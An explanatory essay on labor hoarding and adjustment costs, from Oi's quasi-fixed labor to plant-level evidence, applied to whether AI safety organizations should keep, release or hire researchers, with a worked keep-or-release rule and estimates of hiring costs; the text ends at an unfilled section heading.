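# Labor hoarding and hiring costs in AI safety staffing

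## Why firms keep workers they do not currently need

Labor hoarding is the practice of keeping more workers than current work requires, because releasing them and later replacing them would cost more. For example, a machine shop's orders might drop for two quarters, leaving a trained machinist with perhaps two days of work a week. The owner could save the wage by laying the machinist off. But when orders came back, the machinist might have taken another job, and the shop would have to advertise, interview, and put up with months of slow work and spoiled parts from a new hire. So the owner keeps the machinist, finds some maintenance to do, and accepts a loss for half a year.

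The owner hopes to avoid an adjustment cost, meaning the cost of changing the number or kind of staff, as distinct from the cost of employing them. Pissarides (1991), in *Labour Hoarding in Industrial Countries*, lists several such costs, including redundancy pay, the disruption when remaining workers have to cover other tasks, the skills that leave with the worker, and the loss of goodwill in a firm that will later need its staff to meet tight deadlines. He adds that uncertainty is another reason to keep workers, since a firm may not know at the start of a slump how bad things will get, and may keep everyone until it does. This reasoning assumes that the fall in demand is temporary. Pissarides notes that if the orders are never coming back, the wages saved will probably outweigh the adjustment cost, and the firm does better to let the machinist go.

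Organizations that work on AI safety, meaning research and policy intended to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, must also decide whether to keep workers they do not currently need. Their specialists take a long time to find and train, and their leaders sometimes change their minds about which work matters most. No study has directly estimated the costs of hoarding or releasing staff in this field. The theory and most of the measurements come from manufacturing.

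### A puzzle about output per worker

Economists came to the idea of labor hoarding through statistics on output per worker. According to Biddle (2014), in *The Genealogy of the Labor Hoarding Concept*, most economists in the first half of the twentieth century believed that output per worker rose in recessions. Wesley Mitchell, a founder of the National Bureau of Economic Research, argued in 1913 that employers dismissed their weakest workers first, that overtime in good years tired workers out, and that people worked harder when they feared for their jobs. Paul Douglas supported the argument with figures on Chicago bricklayers, who laid 1,500 to 1,600 bricks in an eight-hour day in 1914–16 but only 700 to 800 in 1918–20. The standard theory of the firm also implied that output per worker should rise, because if a factory keeps the same machines and employs fewer people, each of them has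 more equipment to work with.

Better data showed the reverse. In a study published in 1960, Thor Hultgren, a researcher at Mitchell's bureau, compared the labor hours used per unit of output at the peaks and troughs of individual industries. Hours per unit fell in 83 of 90 expansions and rose in 70 of 99 contractions. Output per hour was therefore mostly procyclical, meaning that it rose in expansions and fell in contractions.

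In a 1962 talk to the American Statistical Association, Arthur Okun suggested that much labor is a fixed cost for fairly long periods, and that it can be profitable for a firm to "stockpile underemployed labor" when the alternative is hiring untrained people in the recovery. Employment then falls by less than output, so output per worker drops. Biddle found no earlier full statement of the modern idea. Two years later Robert Solow called this the labor hoarding mechanism in his presidential address to the Econometric Society. During the Second World War, writers on the economy had already used the phrase to accuse manufacturers of taking on more people than they needed, as insurance against future orders and high turnover, while governments struggled to meet the demands of war production.

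J. M. Clark had already offered an explanation in 1923. He wrote that an employer often benefits from keeping the core of its workforce through a depression, because teaching new people wastes time and certain key workers' experience is too valuable to lose. Clark did not think this protected workers enough, because a layoff costs society more than it costs the employer. Even employers who count their own retraining costs correctly will therefore lay off too many people.

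### Hiring as an investment

Walter Oi gave the argument its standard form in a 1961 doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago and an article the following year. Oi called labor a quasi-fixed factor, an input whose cost is partly variable and partly a fixed investment made at hiring. Oi (1983), in *The Fixed Employment Costs of Specialized Labor*, restates the theory compactly. The variable part is the wage, W, which the firm pays only as long as the worker stays. The fixed part, F, is what the firm spends to recruit and train that worker. Spread over the years the firm expects the worker to stay, with interest, F becomes a yearly charge, q. A firm in equilibrium hires up to the point where the last worker's yearly product is worth

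W + q

since otherwise it would never get its investment back.

Once the firm has made the investment, though, the money is spent whether the worker stays or leaves, so the firm keeps the worker as long as the worker's product is worth more than the wage, W. The value of that product can fall by the charge q before it reaches the wage. As a fraction, this fall is q/(W + q), which Oi calls the "degree of fixity".

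Suppose a machinist earns $60,000 a year and cost the shop $26,000 to recruit and train. Spread over five years at 5 percent interest, that initial cost comes to about $6,000 a year, so the shop hires the machinist only if it expects about $66,000 of product a year. The degree of fixity, the hiring and training share of that total, is 9 percent. A laborer in the same shop earns $40,000 and cost $1,000 to recruit and train, or about $230 a year, for a fixity of just over half a percent. Now suppose the price of everything the shop makes falls by 5 percent. The machinist's product is worth $62,700, still more than the wage, so the shop keeps the machinist. The laborer's product is worth about $38,200, less than the wage, so the shop starts cutting laborers. On this account, skilled workers have steadier jobs because their employers have spent more to hire and train them.

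Oi tested the prediction on occupations in four industries, using surveys from 1928 and 1931. Direct figures on hiring and training costs were scarce, so he used data from International Harvester, a maker of farm machinery, to show that these costs rose with pay, and then used wages as a proxy for fixity. Employment generally fell by less in the high-wage occupations. This fits the theory, but the test is fairly weak because high-wage workers may also be harder to do without for technical reasons. Oi concedes that ordinary theory can explain the larger swings in unskilled employment if unskilled labor is easier to substitute for machinery. He argues that quasi-fixity explains something ordinary theory cannot, which is why labor turnover differs so persistently between occupations. A firm with a large investment in its workers has a reason to adopt policies that keep them from leaving.

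In Oi's model, the firm keeps a worker who still produces more than the wage, but the machinist with two days of work a week probably does not produce that much. Keeping a worker at a current loss makes sense only if the firm expects to benefit later, which depends on how long the slump will last and what a replacement would cost.

### How much labor firms hoard

Jon Fay and James Medoff surveyed factory managers in 1981–82 and published the results in 1985. They sent out 1,498 questionnaires and received 242 that were properly completed. They excluded 68 managers who had never been through a downturn and 6 who had not cut production, which left 168 plants. According to Pissarides, they asked each manager how far paid blue-collar hours had fallen in the plant's most recent slump, and how far they could have fallen if the technical needs of production had been the only consideration. For the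 second question, they told managers to set aside morale, union contracts, company image and the risk that skilled people would not return from layoff. They also asked what other jobs managers had found for their workers, and how much of that work was worth doing.

At the bottom of the slump, the typical plant was paying for about 8 percent more blue-collar hours than its output required. About half of this surplus went into useful work such as maintenance, cleaning and training, which left 4 percent as hoarded labor in the strict sense. Just over half of the plants had moved workers to other tasks. The reassigned hours came to 11 percent of the total at those plants, and managers considered 6 of those 11 points worthwhile. Managers at the other plants thought they could have cut hours by about 4 percent and produced just as much.

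The survey results call for caution because only about one in six responded, and managers were answering a hypothetical question from memory. Ray Fair, an economist who had been estimating "excess labor" from national statistics since the 1960s, compared them with his own series in *Excess Labor and the Business Cycle* (1984). He puts excess hours in the private economy at 4.5 percent in late 1980 and 5.5 percent in early 1982. He considers these figures consistent with the 8 percent from the plants, since a single factory's worst quarter is usually worse than the economy's, and manufacturing probably has deeper slumps than other sectors.

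The agreement is some evidence for the size of the surplus but much weaker evidence for its cause. Fair draws straight lines between the peaks of output per hour and treats every shortfall below the line as excess labor, so his figures would also include shortfalls with other causes. The plant survey is better evidence of the cause because managers were distinguishing what they could have done from what they did.

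A British survey from about the same time had a different result. Researchers at the University of Warwick asked 791 manufacturing employers in 1977–78 how far they could technically reduce their direct production workers if demand for their main product fell. The average answers were 1.5 percent for a 5 percent fall in demand, 4.8 percent for a 10 percent fall and 13.6 percent for a 20 percent fall. When the researchers used these answers to simulate employment in earlier years, the swings were slightly smaller than the actual ones, which implies that British manufacturers in the 1960s and 1970s hoarded no labor and kept only the workers they needed to run their plants. Pissarides doubts the answers because employers could easily have taken the question to be about what they intended to do, 1977–78 was a boom, and some employers may never have experienced such a large fall in demand. The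 American study's design is more convincing, but the Warwick result suggests that some workers who look idle may be part of the minimum crew needed to run a plant.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

The Warwick account is one of several explanations based on technology. A plant built for a certain volume needs a minimum number of people to run at all, so below that volume it has increasing returns, and output per worker falls when output falls, even if hiring is free. Another explanation is that effort and some kinds of work go unmeasured. Workers who slow down when there is little to do, or who spend a slack month overhauling equipment, are recorded as producing less. This explanation overlaps with hoarding, which Pissarides thinks usually involves people working more slowly, and seldom people sitting idle. He would not count useful maintenance as hoarding.

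The explanation that matters most for the theory comes from real business cycle models, which became influential in the 1980s. In these models, shocks to technology change productivity and output follows, rather than the other way around. Economists typically measure the shocks by the Solow residual, the part of output growth not explained by growth in measured capital and labor. If firms hoard labor, the residual falls in a slump even if technology has not changed, because workers stay on the payroll but do less. Burnside, Eichenbaum and Rebelo (1990), in *Labor Hoarding and the Business Cycle*, built hoarding into such a model. This halved their estimate of the variance of technology shocks and reduced the share of output fluctuations that the shocks could explain by 30 to 60 percent, depending on the years they used.

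*The Cyclical Behavior of Labor Productivity* (Biddle, 2014) notes that the long-standing link between productivity and output in the United States began to disappear in the late 1980s. In the recession of 2008–09, output per hour rose while the economy shrank. *A New Interpretation of U.S. Productivity Growth Dynamics, 1950-2023* (Gordon and Sayed, 2024) finds that productivity growth was procyclical from 1950 to 1985, unrelated to the cycle from 1986 to 2006, and procyclical again from 2010 to 2019. In the two big recessions, it moved sharply against the cycle, with growth of 6.6 percent in 2009 and 5.6 percent in 2020.

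This is hard to explain with technology shocks, which should move output and productivity in the same direction. Gordon and Sayed think labor hoarding can still explain it if adjustment costs are considered together with firms' expectations. When changes in demand are erratic, a firm treats them as partly temporary and adjusts its staff only in part. When changes are smaller and tend to persist, as they were between 1986 and 2006, the firm treats them as lasting and adjusts fully, and the link with productivity fades. In 2009 and 2020, on their reading, firms panicked. They laid off far more people than they normally would have for a fall in output of that size, then took years to hire them back, and this rehiring held productivity growth in 2010–19 to 1.1 percent a year instead of 1.9. Other economists attribute the change after 1985 to cheaper hiring and firing, and Gordon himself, writing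 in 2010, had attributed it to managers' growing emphasis on shareholder value. The question is still open, though most of the proposed explanations include adjustment costs and differ on how large they are and how firms respond to them.

Gordon and Sayed also object to the term "labor hoarding" because it covers only firms' slowness to let people go. The same costs make firms slow to hire in an upswing, since a brief rise in demand will not repay the investment in a new worker. The objection is fair, and slow hiring matters as much as slow firing for an organization that is unsure what it will need in two years.

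Firms still hoard labor, at least by the looser measures that official surveys use. The European Central Bank counts the share of euro area firms that report worse business conditions but have not reduced their workforce. In *Holding on*, Bodnár, Botelho and colleagues (2025) found that this share was 17 percent in the third quarter of 2025, down from almost 30 percent in the third quarter of 2022 but above the pre-pandemic average of 13 percent. Firms that kept their staff were less pessimistic about the coming quarter than firms that had cut, as the theory would predict. A second indicator is the share of managers who expect their firm's output to fall and its employment to hold steady or rise. For the whole European Union, it stood at 8.8 in the European Commission's *Business and consumer survey results for August 2026* (2026), after four monthly declines. Unlike Fay and Medoff's survey,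 neither indicator measures surplus hours, so both would count a firm that has a bad quarter but no spare staff as a hoarder.

### The AI safety workforce

People who work on AI safety do roughly three kinds of work. Technical researchers study AI systems. Some try to work out what happens inside a model (a field called interpretability), while others test large language models for dangerous behavior or look for ways to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Governance staff work on laws, standards and company policies, which may involve legal research, lobbying or negotiation. Communications staff explain the risks to the public and to officials, and run campaigns. These kinds of work overlap, particularly governance and communications, and a fair amount of policy research needs a technical background. AI companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic employ some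 of these people on safety teams. Others work at nonprofit research groups, think tanks, advocacy organizations, universities and government agencies.

The AI safety field is very small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a count posted on an online forum for people interested in the subject, estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The technical figure covers 67 active organizations and the non-technical figure 49, so the average organization has nine or ten people. Extrapolating the post's growth rates (21 percent a year for technical staff and around 30 percent for non-technical) for another year gives a total near 1,400 for 2026.

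These numbers are rough and probably low. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output, then made what the author calls an intuitive guess for each organization. At the large companies, the count includes only teams that work on safety full time, so it misses people who work on it part time. One reader thought that dozens of organizations were missing. Another noticed that the 2025 version had more than doubled the earlier estimate for 2016, and inferred that the true current total might be 50 to 100 percent higher, or between 1,650 and 2,200. However, part of that revision comes from the new version's assumption that each organization has always had its present staff, which inflates the figures for the early years. At least one error also makes the total too high, since one organization appears twice in the table.

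Even at 2,200 people, the field would be smaller than many single companies, which affects how well the theory applies to it. Oi came to believe that heavy investment in training people for one employer makes sense only in firms with a thousand or more workers, and that firms with poor odds of survival will not spend much on recruiting and training. Most AI safety organizations are a hundredth of that size, and many depend on grants. Their staff's knowledge is also useful to other employers in the field. A researcher whom one group releases may join another within weeks, so the first group loses its investment but the field keeps the researcher's skills. The wartime complaint about hoarding applies here too, since other organizations cannot hire a specialist whose employer keeps them on work of little value.

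AI safety organizations differ from machine shops most in what counts as a slump. A machine shop has a slump when its orders fall. An AI safety organization mostly has no orders, and demand for its work depends on what its leaders and funders judge will reduce the risk. Its equivalent of a slump is a fall in the judged value of one kind of work, often while another kind gains value. For example, its leaders might decide that interpretability is progressing too slowly to matter and that the next two years of legislation will matter a great deal. The organization would then have less need for its interpretability researchers, as a machine shop does for its machinists in a slump, but it would also have other useful work that the researchers may or may not be suited for. The managers in Fay and Medoff's study had a milder form of this problem when they sent machine operators to clean and repair.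 They estimated that nearly half of the reassigned hours went into work that was not worth doing.

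## When keeping a worker costs less than replacing one

Suppose an organization employs a researcher who costs w a month in pay and benefits, and whose work is now worth only v a month, which is less. Every month that the researcher stays, the organization loses w − v. Letting the researcher go would end the loss but bring on two other costs. The release cost, F, comes at once and covers severance, management time, and harm to morale and to the organization's reputation as an employer. The replacement cost, H, comes later, when the work picks up and the organization fills the post again. It covers search, selection, supervision, and the output lost while the new person learns. (Oi's F was the cost of recruiting and training, which is part of H here.)

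The organization does not know how long the slump will last. The simplest assumption is that it has the same chance, p, of ending in any given month, so that it lasts 1/p months on average. A slump with an expected length of a year has a p of 1/12. Costs that fall later also matter a little less than costs today, so let r be a monthly discount rate. The expected cost of keeping the researcher until the slump ends is then

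(w − v)/(r + p)

If r is zero, this is just the monthly loss times the expected number of months. Releasing the researcher costs F today and H whenever the slump ends, which in today's money comes to

F + pH/(r + p)

Multiplying both amounts by r + p and comparing them gives the rule. The organization should keep the researcher if

w − v < pH + (r + p)F

The same inequality describes the choice one month at a time. Keeping the researcher for another month costs w − v. In exchange, the organization avoids both H and F if the slump ends that month, which has probability p. It also gains a month's interest, rF, by delaying the release cost.

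If the work is never coming back, p is zero and the rule becomes w − v < rF. Hardly any worker meets this condition, because the monthly loss would have to be smaller than the interest on the release cost. Pissarides makes this point about orders that are gone for good. But a worker who still produces more than the wage, as in Oi's model, is worth keeping however long the slump lasts. The rule also assumes that the organization will still want the post filled when the slump ends, which may not be true if very capable AI arrives within a few years.

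### A worked example

Take a researcher who costs $15,000 a month and whose current work is worth $5,000. Replacing this person would cost $120,000, and releasing them would cost $20,000. These figures are illustrative, not measurements, and r is zero to keep the arithmetic simple. The monthly loss is $10,000 and the costs of letting the researcher go add up to $140,000, so the break-even slump is

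(H + F)/(w − v) = 14 months

An organization that expects a slump of 12 months should keep the researcher, and one that expects 24 months should not.

A third option is to give the researcher other useful work, which raises v. If the policy team has work for the researcher worth $10,000 a month, the monthly loss halves and the break-even slump doubles to 28 months.

| Expected slump | Keep on current work | Keep on other useful work | Release and replace later |
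|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $120,000 | $60,000 | $140,000 |
| 24 months | $240,000 | $120,000 | $140,000 |

If the researcher has other work to do, they are worth keeping even through the longer slump. But keeping them saves only $20,000 in that case, so releasing them is cheaper if they need retraining that costs more than that.

The discount rate makes little difference over such short periods. At 0.5 percent a month, the break-even slump is 14.1 months instead of 14. The size of H and F matters far more, and the evidence on it is poor. *Adjustment Costs in Factor Demand* (Hamermesh and Pfann, 1996), a survey of research up to the mid-1990s, reports that some studies of company accounts put the cost of adjusting staff as high as a year's pay for the average worker. Economists' estimates based on changes in employment were less than a quarter of a year's pay. For the researcher in the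 example, the combined cost would be $180,000 at the high end and $45,000 at the low end, and the break-even slump would be between four and a half and 18 months. The accounting studies also suggest that the cost rises steeply with skill and that hiring costs more than letting people go.

Because p is constant, the length of the slump so far is not in itself a reason to change course. If the organization expected a 12-month slump at the start and still thinks p is 1/12 after ten months, it should expect 12 more months, and keeping the researcher is still cheaper. But a long slump is often a sign that work is slow to return, so the organization may need to lower its estimate of p. In the example, it should let the researcher go once that estimate falls below about 7 percent a month.

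A correct decision will often look like a mistake afterwards. If a slump is expected to last 12 months, there is still a 31 percent chance that it will last more than 14, in which case releasing the researcher at the start would have been cheaper. If it is expected to last 24 months, there is a 44 percent chance that it will end within 14, and keeping the researcher would have been cheaper.

The researcher may also resign before the slump ends, which would stop the monthly loss without a release cost. This possibility slightly strengthens the case for waiting. If the chance of resignation is 2 percent a month, the break-even length of the slump rises to 14.6 months.

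### Three shapes of adjustment cost

The rule treats H and F as costs per person, so releasing ten people costs ten times as much as releasing one. Adjustment costs can also scale in other ways, and how they scale determines how staffing changes over time.

For decades most economists assumed that the cost was quadratic, meaning that it rises with the square of the number of people hired or released. Releasing ten people at once would cost a hundred times as much as releasing one. An organization with such costs spreads out its hiring and releases, closing a fixed fraction of the gap between its current and ideal size in each period. If the ideal size drops from 40 people to 30 and the organization closes half the gap each quarter, staffing falls to 35 after one quarter, between 32 and 33 after two, and about 31 after three. Such an organization is nearly always adjusting, and even a small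 change in conditions leads it to hire or release someone.

Hamermesh and Pfann trace this assumption to a 1960 study of a paint manufacturer by Charles Holt and colleagues. Holt's group drew the cost of hiring and layoffs as a bent line, then drew a quadratic curve over it as a "suitable first approximation", and noted that the curve did not have to be symmetrical. Later researchers kept the curve, made it symmetrical, and mostly forgot that it was an approximation. The curve made the mathematics easy and let them treat a whole economy as if it were one large firm.

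If the cost is proportional, as in the keep-or-release rule, every hire costs H and every release costs F, so small changes cost as much per person as large ones. This creates a range of inaction, in which neither hiring nor releasing staff is worth the cost. An organization of 40 whose ideal size drops to 38 stays at 40. If the ideal drops to 30, it releases people immediately but stops somewhat above 30, where one more release would cost more than it saved.

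A cost that is fixed per episode of hiring or firing is the same whether one person is involved or ten. In Hamermesh and Pfann's example, a university economics department looking for assistant professors has to advertise, sort through many applications, book interview rooms at the annual conference and send a team of interviewers, whether it wants one hire or six. An employer with costs like these lets the gap between its current and desired staffing build up and then closes it all at once, so it might stay at 40 people for three years and then drop to 30 in a month.

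Most employers probably face a mixture of per-person and fixed costs when they cut staff. In a round of layoffs, an employer pays severance to each person who leaves, but the layoffs also unsettle everyone who stays, and may do so about as much if four people leave as if six do.

### Evidence from individual plants

Economists had to look at individual workplaces to find out which shape fits. Hamermesh (1988), in *Labor Demand and the Structure of Adjustment Costs*, studied monthly employment from 1983 to 1987 at seven factories owned by one large American corporation. Output varied a good deal from month to month, but the number of production workers hardly changed, except for a few large jumps around the time of the largest changes in output. When Hamermesh added the seven plants together, the jumps disappeared and total employment seemed to follow output smoothly. Anyone who had seen only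 the totals would have concluded that the quadratic model was right.

Hamermesh then fitted two statistical models to the plant records, one in which employment adjusts smoothly and one in which it either stays the same or jumps straight to the plant's new ideal level. The second model fitted much better. By its estimates, a plant's ideal employment had to differ from its actual employment by about 60 percent before the company changed the number of workers. Smaller changes in demand probably led to overtime and harder work instead. In the totals for all seven plants, the estimated threshold was close to zero.

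The 60 percent figure should not be applied to other employers, because all seven plants belonged to one company, much of the movement came from temporary layoffs, and Hamermesh warns that the plants may be quite untypical of industry. Hamermesh and Pfann's survey includes a study of airline mechanics at seven firms, where employment changed once demand had shifted by more than 5 percent. The factories were probably replacing leavers all the time without much trouble, since nearly 1 percent of workers in their industry quit every month. Hamermesh infers that the fixed cost came from changing the size of the workforce, because a production line or a shift runs best with a full crew. A research group has no production line, so its fixed costs are more likely to come from hiring rounds and reorganizations.

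Other studies support the general finding. The survey lists eleven that used data on individual employers, from Pennsylvania dairy farms to lumber mills in the American Northwest, and none of them supports smooth, symmetrical adjustment. This evidence is stronger than it seems because many of the studies had only annual figures, which hide months when the workforce didn't change. If a plant leaves its workforce unchanged in four months out of five, and the months are independent, it will go a whole year without a change only about 7 percent of the time. But the studies do not agree on what form the costs take. Some found fixed costs, some found proportional ones, and some found only that hiring and releasing workers cost different amounts. Hamermesh and Pfann think the form probably varies with workers' skills and the kind of shocks an employer faces.

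Later work has kept to this view. Cooper, Haltiwanger and Willis, in *Dynamics of Labor Demand*, start from the fact that growth in hours and growth in employment move in opposite directions at individual plants but in the same direction in national figures. They could reproduce the plant-level pattern only with adjustment costs that depart from the smooth quadratic kind. Elsby, Michaels and Ratner (2019) treat the prevalence of inaction as a key fact about workplaces that any model of employment should capture. In *Persistence of Shocks and the Reallocation of Labor*, Roys (2016) tested a model on French firms and found that modest adjustment costs were enough to produce the observed amount of inaction. The model also predicts that firms respond differently to temporary and permanent shocks, as they should if p matters.

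### Why release costs also discourage hiring

A manager who expects to pay F one day has a reason not to hire. Suppose the organization in the example expects to need a new post for five years, then close it and release whoever holds it. On top of the $15,000 monthly cost of employing someone, it has to recover $120,000 for hiring and $20,000 for the release over those 60 months, or $2,333 a month. It should therefore hire only if the new person's work will be worth at least $17,333 a month. It should keep a current researcher through a slump with an expected length of 12 months as long as their work is worth more than $3,333 a month. Between those two values, the organization neither hires nor releases anyone.

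The gap between the thresholds for keeping and hiring a worker widens if conditions change faster. If slumps last 10 months on average and a new post is likely to be useful for only two years, the organization should keep anyone whose work is worth more than $1,000 a month, but should not hire anyone whose work is worth less than $20,833 a month. It becomes more reluctant to lay off or hire because it is more likely to have to reverse either decision soon.

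Bentolila and Bertola (1990), in *Firing Costs and Labour Demand*, worked this out for a firm whose demand drifts up and down unpredictably instead of switching between good times and bad. An early version is a chapter of Bertola's doctoral thesis, *Adjustment Costs and Dynamic Factor Demands* (1988). The firm compares the present value of what its last worker is likely to produce from now on with the present value of the wages it would pay. It dismisses the worker if the product falls short of the wages by more than F, hires another if the product exceeds them by more than H, and otherwise does nothing. Bertola calls the range in between a corridor. When demand is more variable, the corridor widens on both sides. If a firm dismisses a worker in a bad month and the next month is good, it will have paid F and will soon pay H, and it could have avoided both by waiting.

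In this model, firing costs affect firing much more than hiring. A firm about to dismiss someone must pay F in full immediately, while a firm about to hire would pay it much later, if at all, since the worker may resign first. At Bertola's discount rate of 15 percent a year, a dollar of severance due in ten years is worth about 25 cents today. Bertola estimated that halving 1975–86 firing costs would lower the workforce size at which firms start dismissing people by about a third in France, Germany and Italy, and by 16 percent in Britain, where firing costs were already low. The workforce size at which firms start hiring would barely change.

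These firms expected to grow and to keep most people for a long time. For an AI safety organization that thinks it may change direction in two years, a dollar of release costs at that point is worth about 76 cents today at the same discount rate, so F should deter hiring considerably more than it did for the manufacturers in Bertola's calculations.

Bentolila and Bertola also found that firing costs slightly raise average employment over the long run, because they prevent more dismissals in bad times than hires in good times. This result may not extend to jobs that take a long time to learn. *On-the-Job Learning, Firing Costs, and Employment*, a theoretical paper, finds that the effect weakens when workers learn on the job, and that higher firing costs tend to reduce average employment if workers learn enough.

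The balance between hiring and firing costs also differs between countries. In Hamermesh and Pfann's survey, studies of Dutch and British manufacturers found that expanding the workforce cost more than cutting it, while a study of large Italian firms found the opposite. This fits Bertola's ranking of dismissal laws, in which Italy's were the strictest of the three and Britain's the loosest.

### Idle workers and unsold goods

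In *Labor Hoarding and Inventories*, Wen (2005) argues that adjustment costs alone cannot explain labor hoarding. A manufacturer with too few orders can have its otherwise idle workers make goods for stock and sell the goods when demand recovers, which also saves the cost of layoffs and rehiring. Storage is usually cheap compared with labor. Wen roughly estimates that a typical American firm spends about 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on wages and about 10 cents on holding inventories.

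In Wen's model, a firm hires workers, gets an imperfect signal about demand, decides how many of them to put to work, and then learns how much it can sell. It leaves workers idle only if not producing saves more than the extra stock would be worth, and only if it learns something new between hiring and production. Without new information, it would follow its original plan and use everyone it hired.

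The argument is sound, but it fits within the keep-or-release rule. Making goods for stock is useful work, so v should be the value of the best thing a worker could be doing, including work that will be useful only later. A manager who sets v at zero because there are no orders this month will release people too soon. Researchers can also work ahead by writing software tools or preparing datasets before anyone needs them. Some of this work may lose its value quickly as AI models change, and a lobbyist cannot store up meetings with legislators.

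### Managers who dislike firing people

A simpler explanation for hoarding is that managers hate to fire anyone. The short Econlib blog post *Labor Hoarding and Labor Demand Elasticity* points out that this "firing aversion" would explain hoarding just as well as planning ahead does. If many employers dismiss people only as a last resort, for purely psychological reasons, they will keep surplus staff in a slump whether or not it saves money.

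The two explanations make different predictions about who stays and for how long. If managers follow the rule, they should be most reluctant to dismiss people who are expensive to replace, and should start dismissing staff sooner when they expect a long slump. Some evidence fits these predictions. Oi found that high-wage jobs were steadier, and in the European Central Bank's survey, firms that kept their staff were less pessimistic. But neither finding is conclusive, because managers may also feel worst about dismissing skilled colleagues they have known for years, and may talk themselves into optimism to avoid doing it.

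This aversion can be measured in dollars. A manager who keeps the researcher in the example through an expected 24-month slump is spending $240,000 to avoid $140,000 in costs. Unless the manager has misjudged the costs or the slump, the organization is paying the other $100,000 to spare the manager an unpleasant conversation. Some of that may be worth paying if colleagues would also be upset, but that part belongs in F, and the manager should be able to say what harm it would prevent.

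Managers can check their own motives by imagining that the researcher resigned tomorrow. A resignation saves the monthly loss and costs H later, but avoids paying F. In the example, the resignation would be bad news if the slump was expected to last less than 12 months and a relief if it was expected to last longer. Between 12 and 14 months, a manager could welcome a resignation and still be right not to dismiss the researcher. Beyond 14 months, a manager who would welcome a resignation but still keeps the researcher is probably not doing it to save money.

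Econlib also argues that wages affect how many workers firms hoard, even when the underlying problem is a lack of demand. The rule implies the same. If the researcher accepted a temporary pay cut of 20 percent, the monthly loss would fall from $10,000 to $7,000 and the break-even slump would lengthen from 14 months to 20.

### What value means without sales

A machine shop can estimate v from what customers pay for its parts. Most AI safety organizations have no such price, because funders pay for the work but do not buy its output, and the people it is meant to benefit pay nothing. The closest evidence on such employers in Hamermesh and Pfann's survey is a study of American local governments in the 1970s, which found no sign that the cost per person rises with the size of the change in staffing. That is consistent with proportional adjustment costs and suggests that the rule's basic structure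 can hold for employers that sell nothing, but it does not help estimate v.

A month of someone's work can be valued at $5,000 if the organization's leaders would be equally happy with an extra $5,000 for the best project they cannot currently afford. The loss, w − v, is then what the organization gives up by paying this person instead of funding that project. H and F should be in the same units. If senior researchers spend 100 hours on interviews and supervision, the cost is the value of the work they would otherwise have done, which may be much more than their pay.

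With this definition, v can fall even if the researcher's work is as good as ever. Suppose a month of interpretability research was worth $10,000, and then an opening in the legislature doubles what a dollar can achieve in policy work. If policy is now the best use of extra money, the same research is worth $5,000.

The chance of recovery, p, is also harder to estimate when the slump is a loss of confidence in the work. A manufacturer can look at how long past recessions lasted, but leaders who have lost confidence in a line of research have to estimate how likely they are to change their minds again. They cannot assume that their old view will return, because if they expect to think better of the research in a year, they should already think better of it now. Recovery would have to come from a change in circumstances, such as a new law that creates demand for the work, or from surprising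 results, which could also convince them that the research is worth even less than they thought.

Finally, the rule assumes that the organization can afford to wait. Suppose a group of ten people keeps three researchers like the one in the example through a slump expected to last 12 months. Its expected loss is $360,000, with about a one-in-seven chance of losing more than $720,000. A large company could absorb this, but a group that lives on grants may run out of money before the slump ends and have to let go of people it would have been cheaper to keep.

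## What it costs to hire, train and replace an AI safety researcher

In the worked example, the replacement cost, H, was $120,000, or eight months of the researcher's pay. No AI safety organization has published a figure for H, so the best alternative is to estimate it part by part and compare the total with what other employers pay to replace staff.

### Hiring costs in ordinary firms

Some of the best data come from *The costs of hiring skilled workers* (Blatter, Muehlemann and Schenker, 2012), which used a detailed survey of Swiss firms about recruiting skilled workers and getting them up to speed. The average hire cost between 10 and 17 weeks of wages, depending on firm size. Costs were higher for more demanding jobs, and fell by more than 5 percent for each additional percentage point of unemployment. For a researcher who costs $15,000 a month, 10 to 17 weeks of pay is $35,000 to $59,000.

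*Hiring costs and labor market tightness* (2018), a later Swiss study, puts the average hiring cost at about 16 weeks of wages. Search accounts for only 21 percent of that. Another 26 percent is time colleagues lose helping the new person informally, and the remaining 53 percent comes from formal instruction and low productivity at the start. Nearly four-fifths of the cost therefore arises after the employer has found someone. German firms spend less, with Muehlemann's *The Structure of Hiring Costs in Germany* reporting an average of just over eight weeks of wages, or 4,700 euros.

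Firms in both countries also pay more per hire when they hire more people. In Switzerland, the cost of one additional hire reached 24 weeks of wages. In Germany, 1 percent more hires raised total hiring costs by 1.3 percent. If the German relationship held for a small research group, four replacements in one year would cost about six times as much as one, or 50 percent more per person. Releasing a whole team and rebuilding it later would then cost considerably more than the keep-or-release rule implies, since the rule uses the same H for everyone.

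Blatter and colleagues found no sign of a fixed cost per round of hiring in the Swiss survey. This need not conflict with the fixed cost Hamermesh inferred at factories, which came from changing the size of the workforce. Many of the Swiss hires presumably replaced people who had left, so they didn't change the size of the workforce.

### Search and selection

AI safety organizations have little trouble attracting applicants. In 2026, one reported 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Employers reportedly spend between 30 seconds and about five minutes on each application, so a first reading of all 670 would take about 6 to 56 hours. That staff time costs little compared with eight months of a researcher's pay.

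Choosing among plausible candidates is hard. The most detailed account comes from MATS Research, which runs a fixed-term, mentored fellowship of the kind through which many people enter the field. In late 2025 it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They put the most weight on having worked with a candidate directly, or on a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgment they trusted. They found degrees, interviews and even publications less informative, and ordinary academic references nearly useless, because professors so routinely call their students brilliant. Fellowships help because they let a possible employer watch someone work for months, but some interviewees thought even three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

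Selection costs also depend on the kind of researcher. An earlier MATS report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones et al., 2024), based on 31 interviews, distinguishes researchers who quickly run experiments within an established line of work from conceptual researchers, who develop new theories and research directions. Employers can identify a good experimenter fairly well from a résumé and a timed coding test. For conceptual researchers, most interviewees trusted a series of conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. If three experts each spent five hours a week on this for three weeks, one candidate would take up 45 hours of senior time.

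Some hiring processes are much longer. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a post managing a small team, including eight hours of work tests, several interviews with the organization's leaders and a work trial. Much of that effort fell on the candidate, but the employer also had a vacancy, which costs it the value of the lost work minus the pay it saves. If a trained researcher's work is worth $18,000 a month and the researcher costs $15,000 a month, an eight-month vacancy costs $24,000.

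These accounts are employers' own descriptions of what they do, and most come from a small circle. MATS calls its report a synthesis of impressions and says it conducted few governance interviews. None of the interviewees said how many hours or how much money they had spent on a hire.

### Senior people's time

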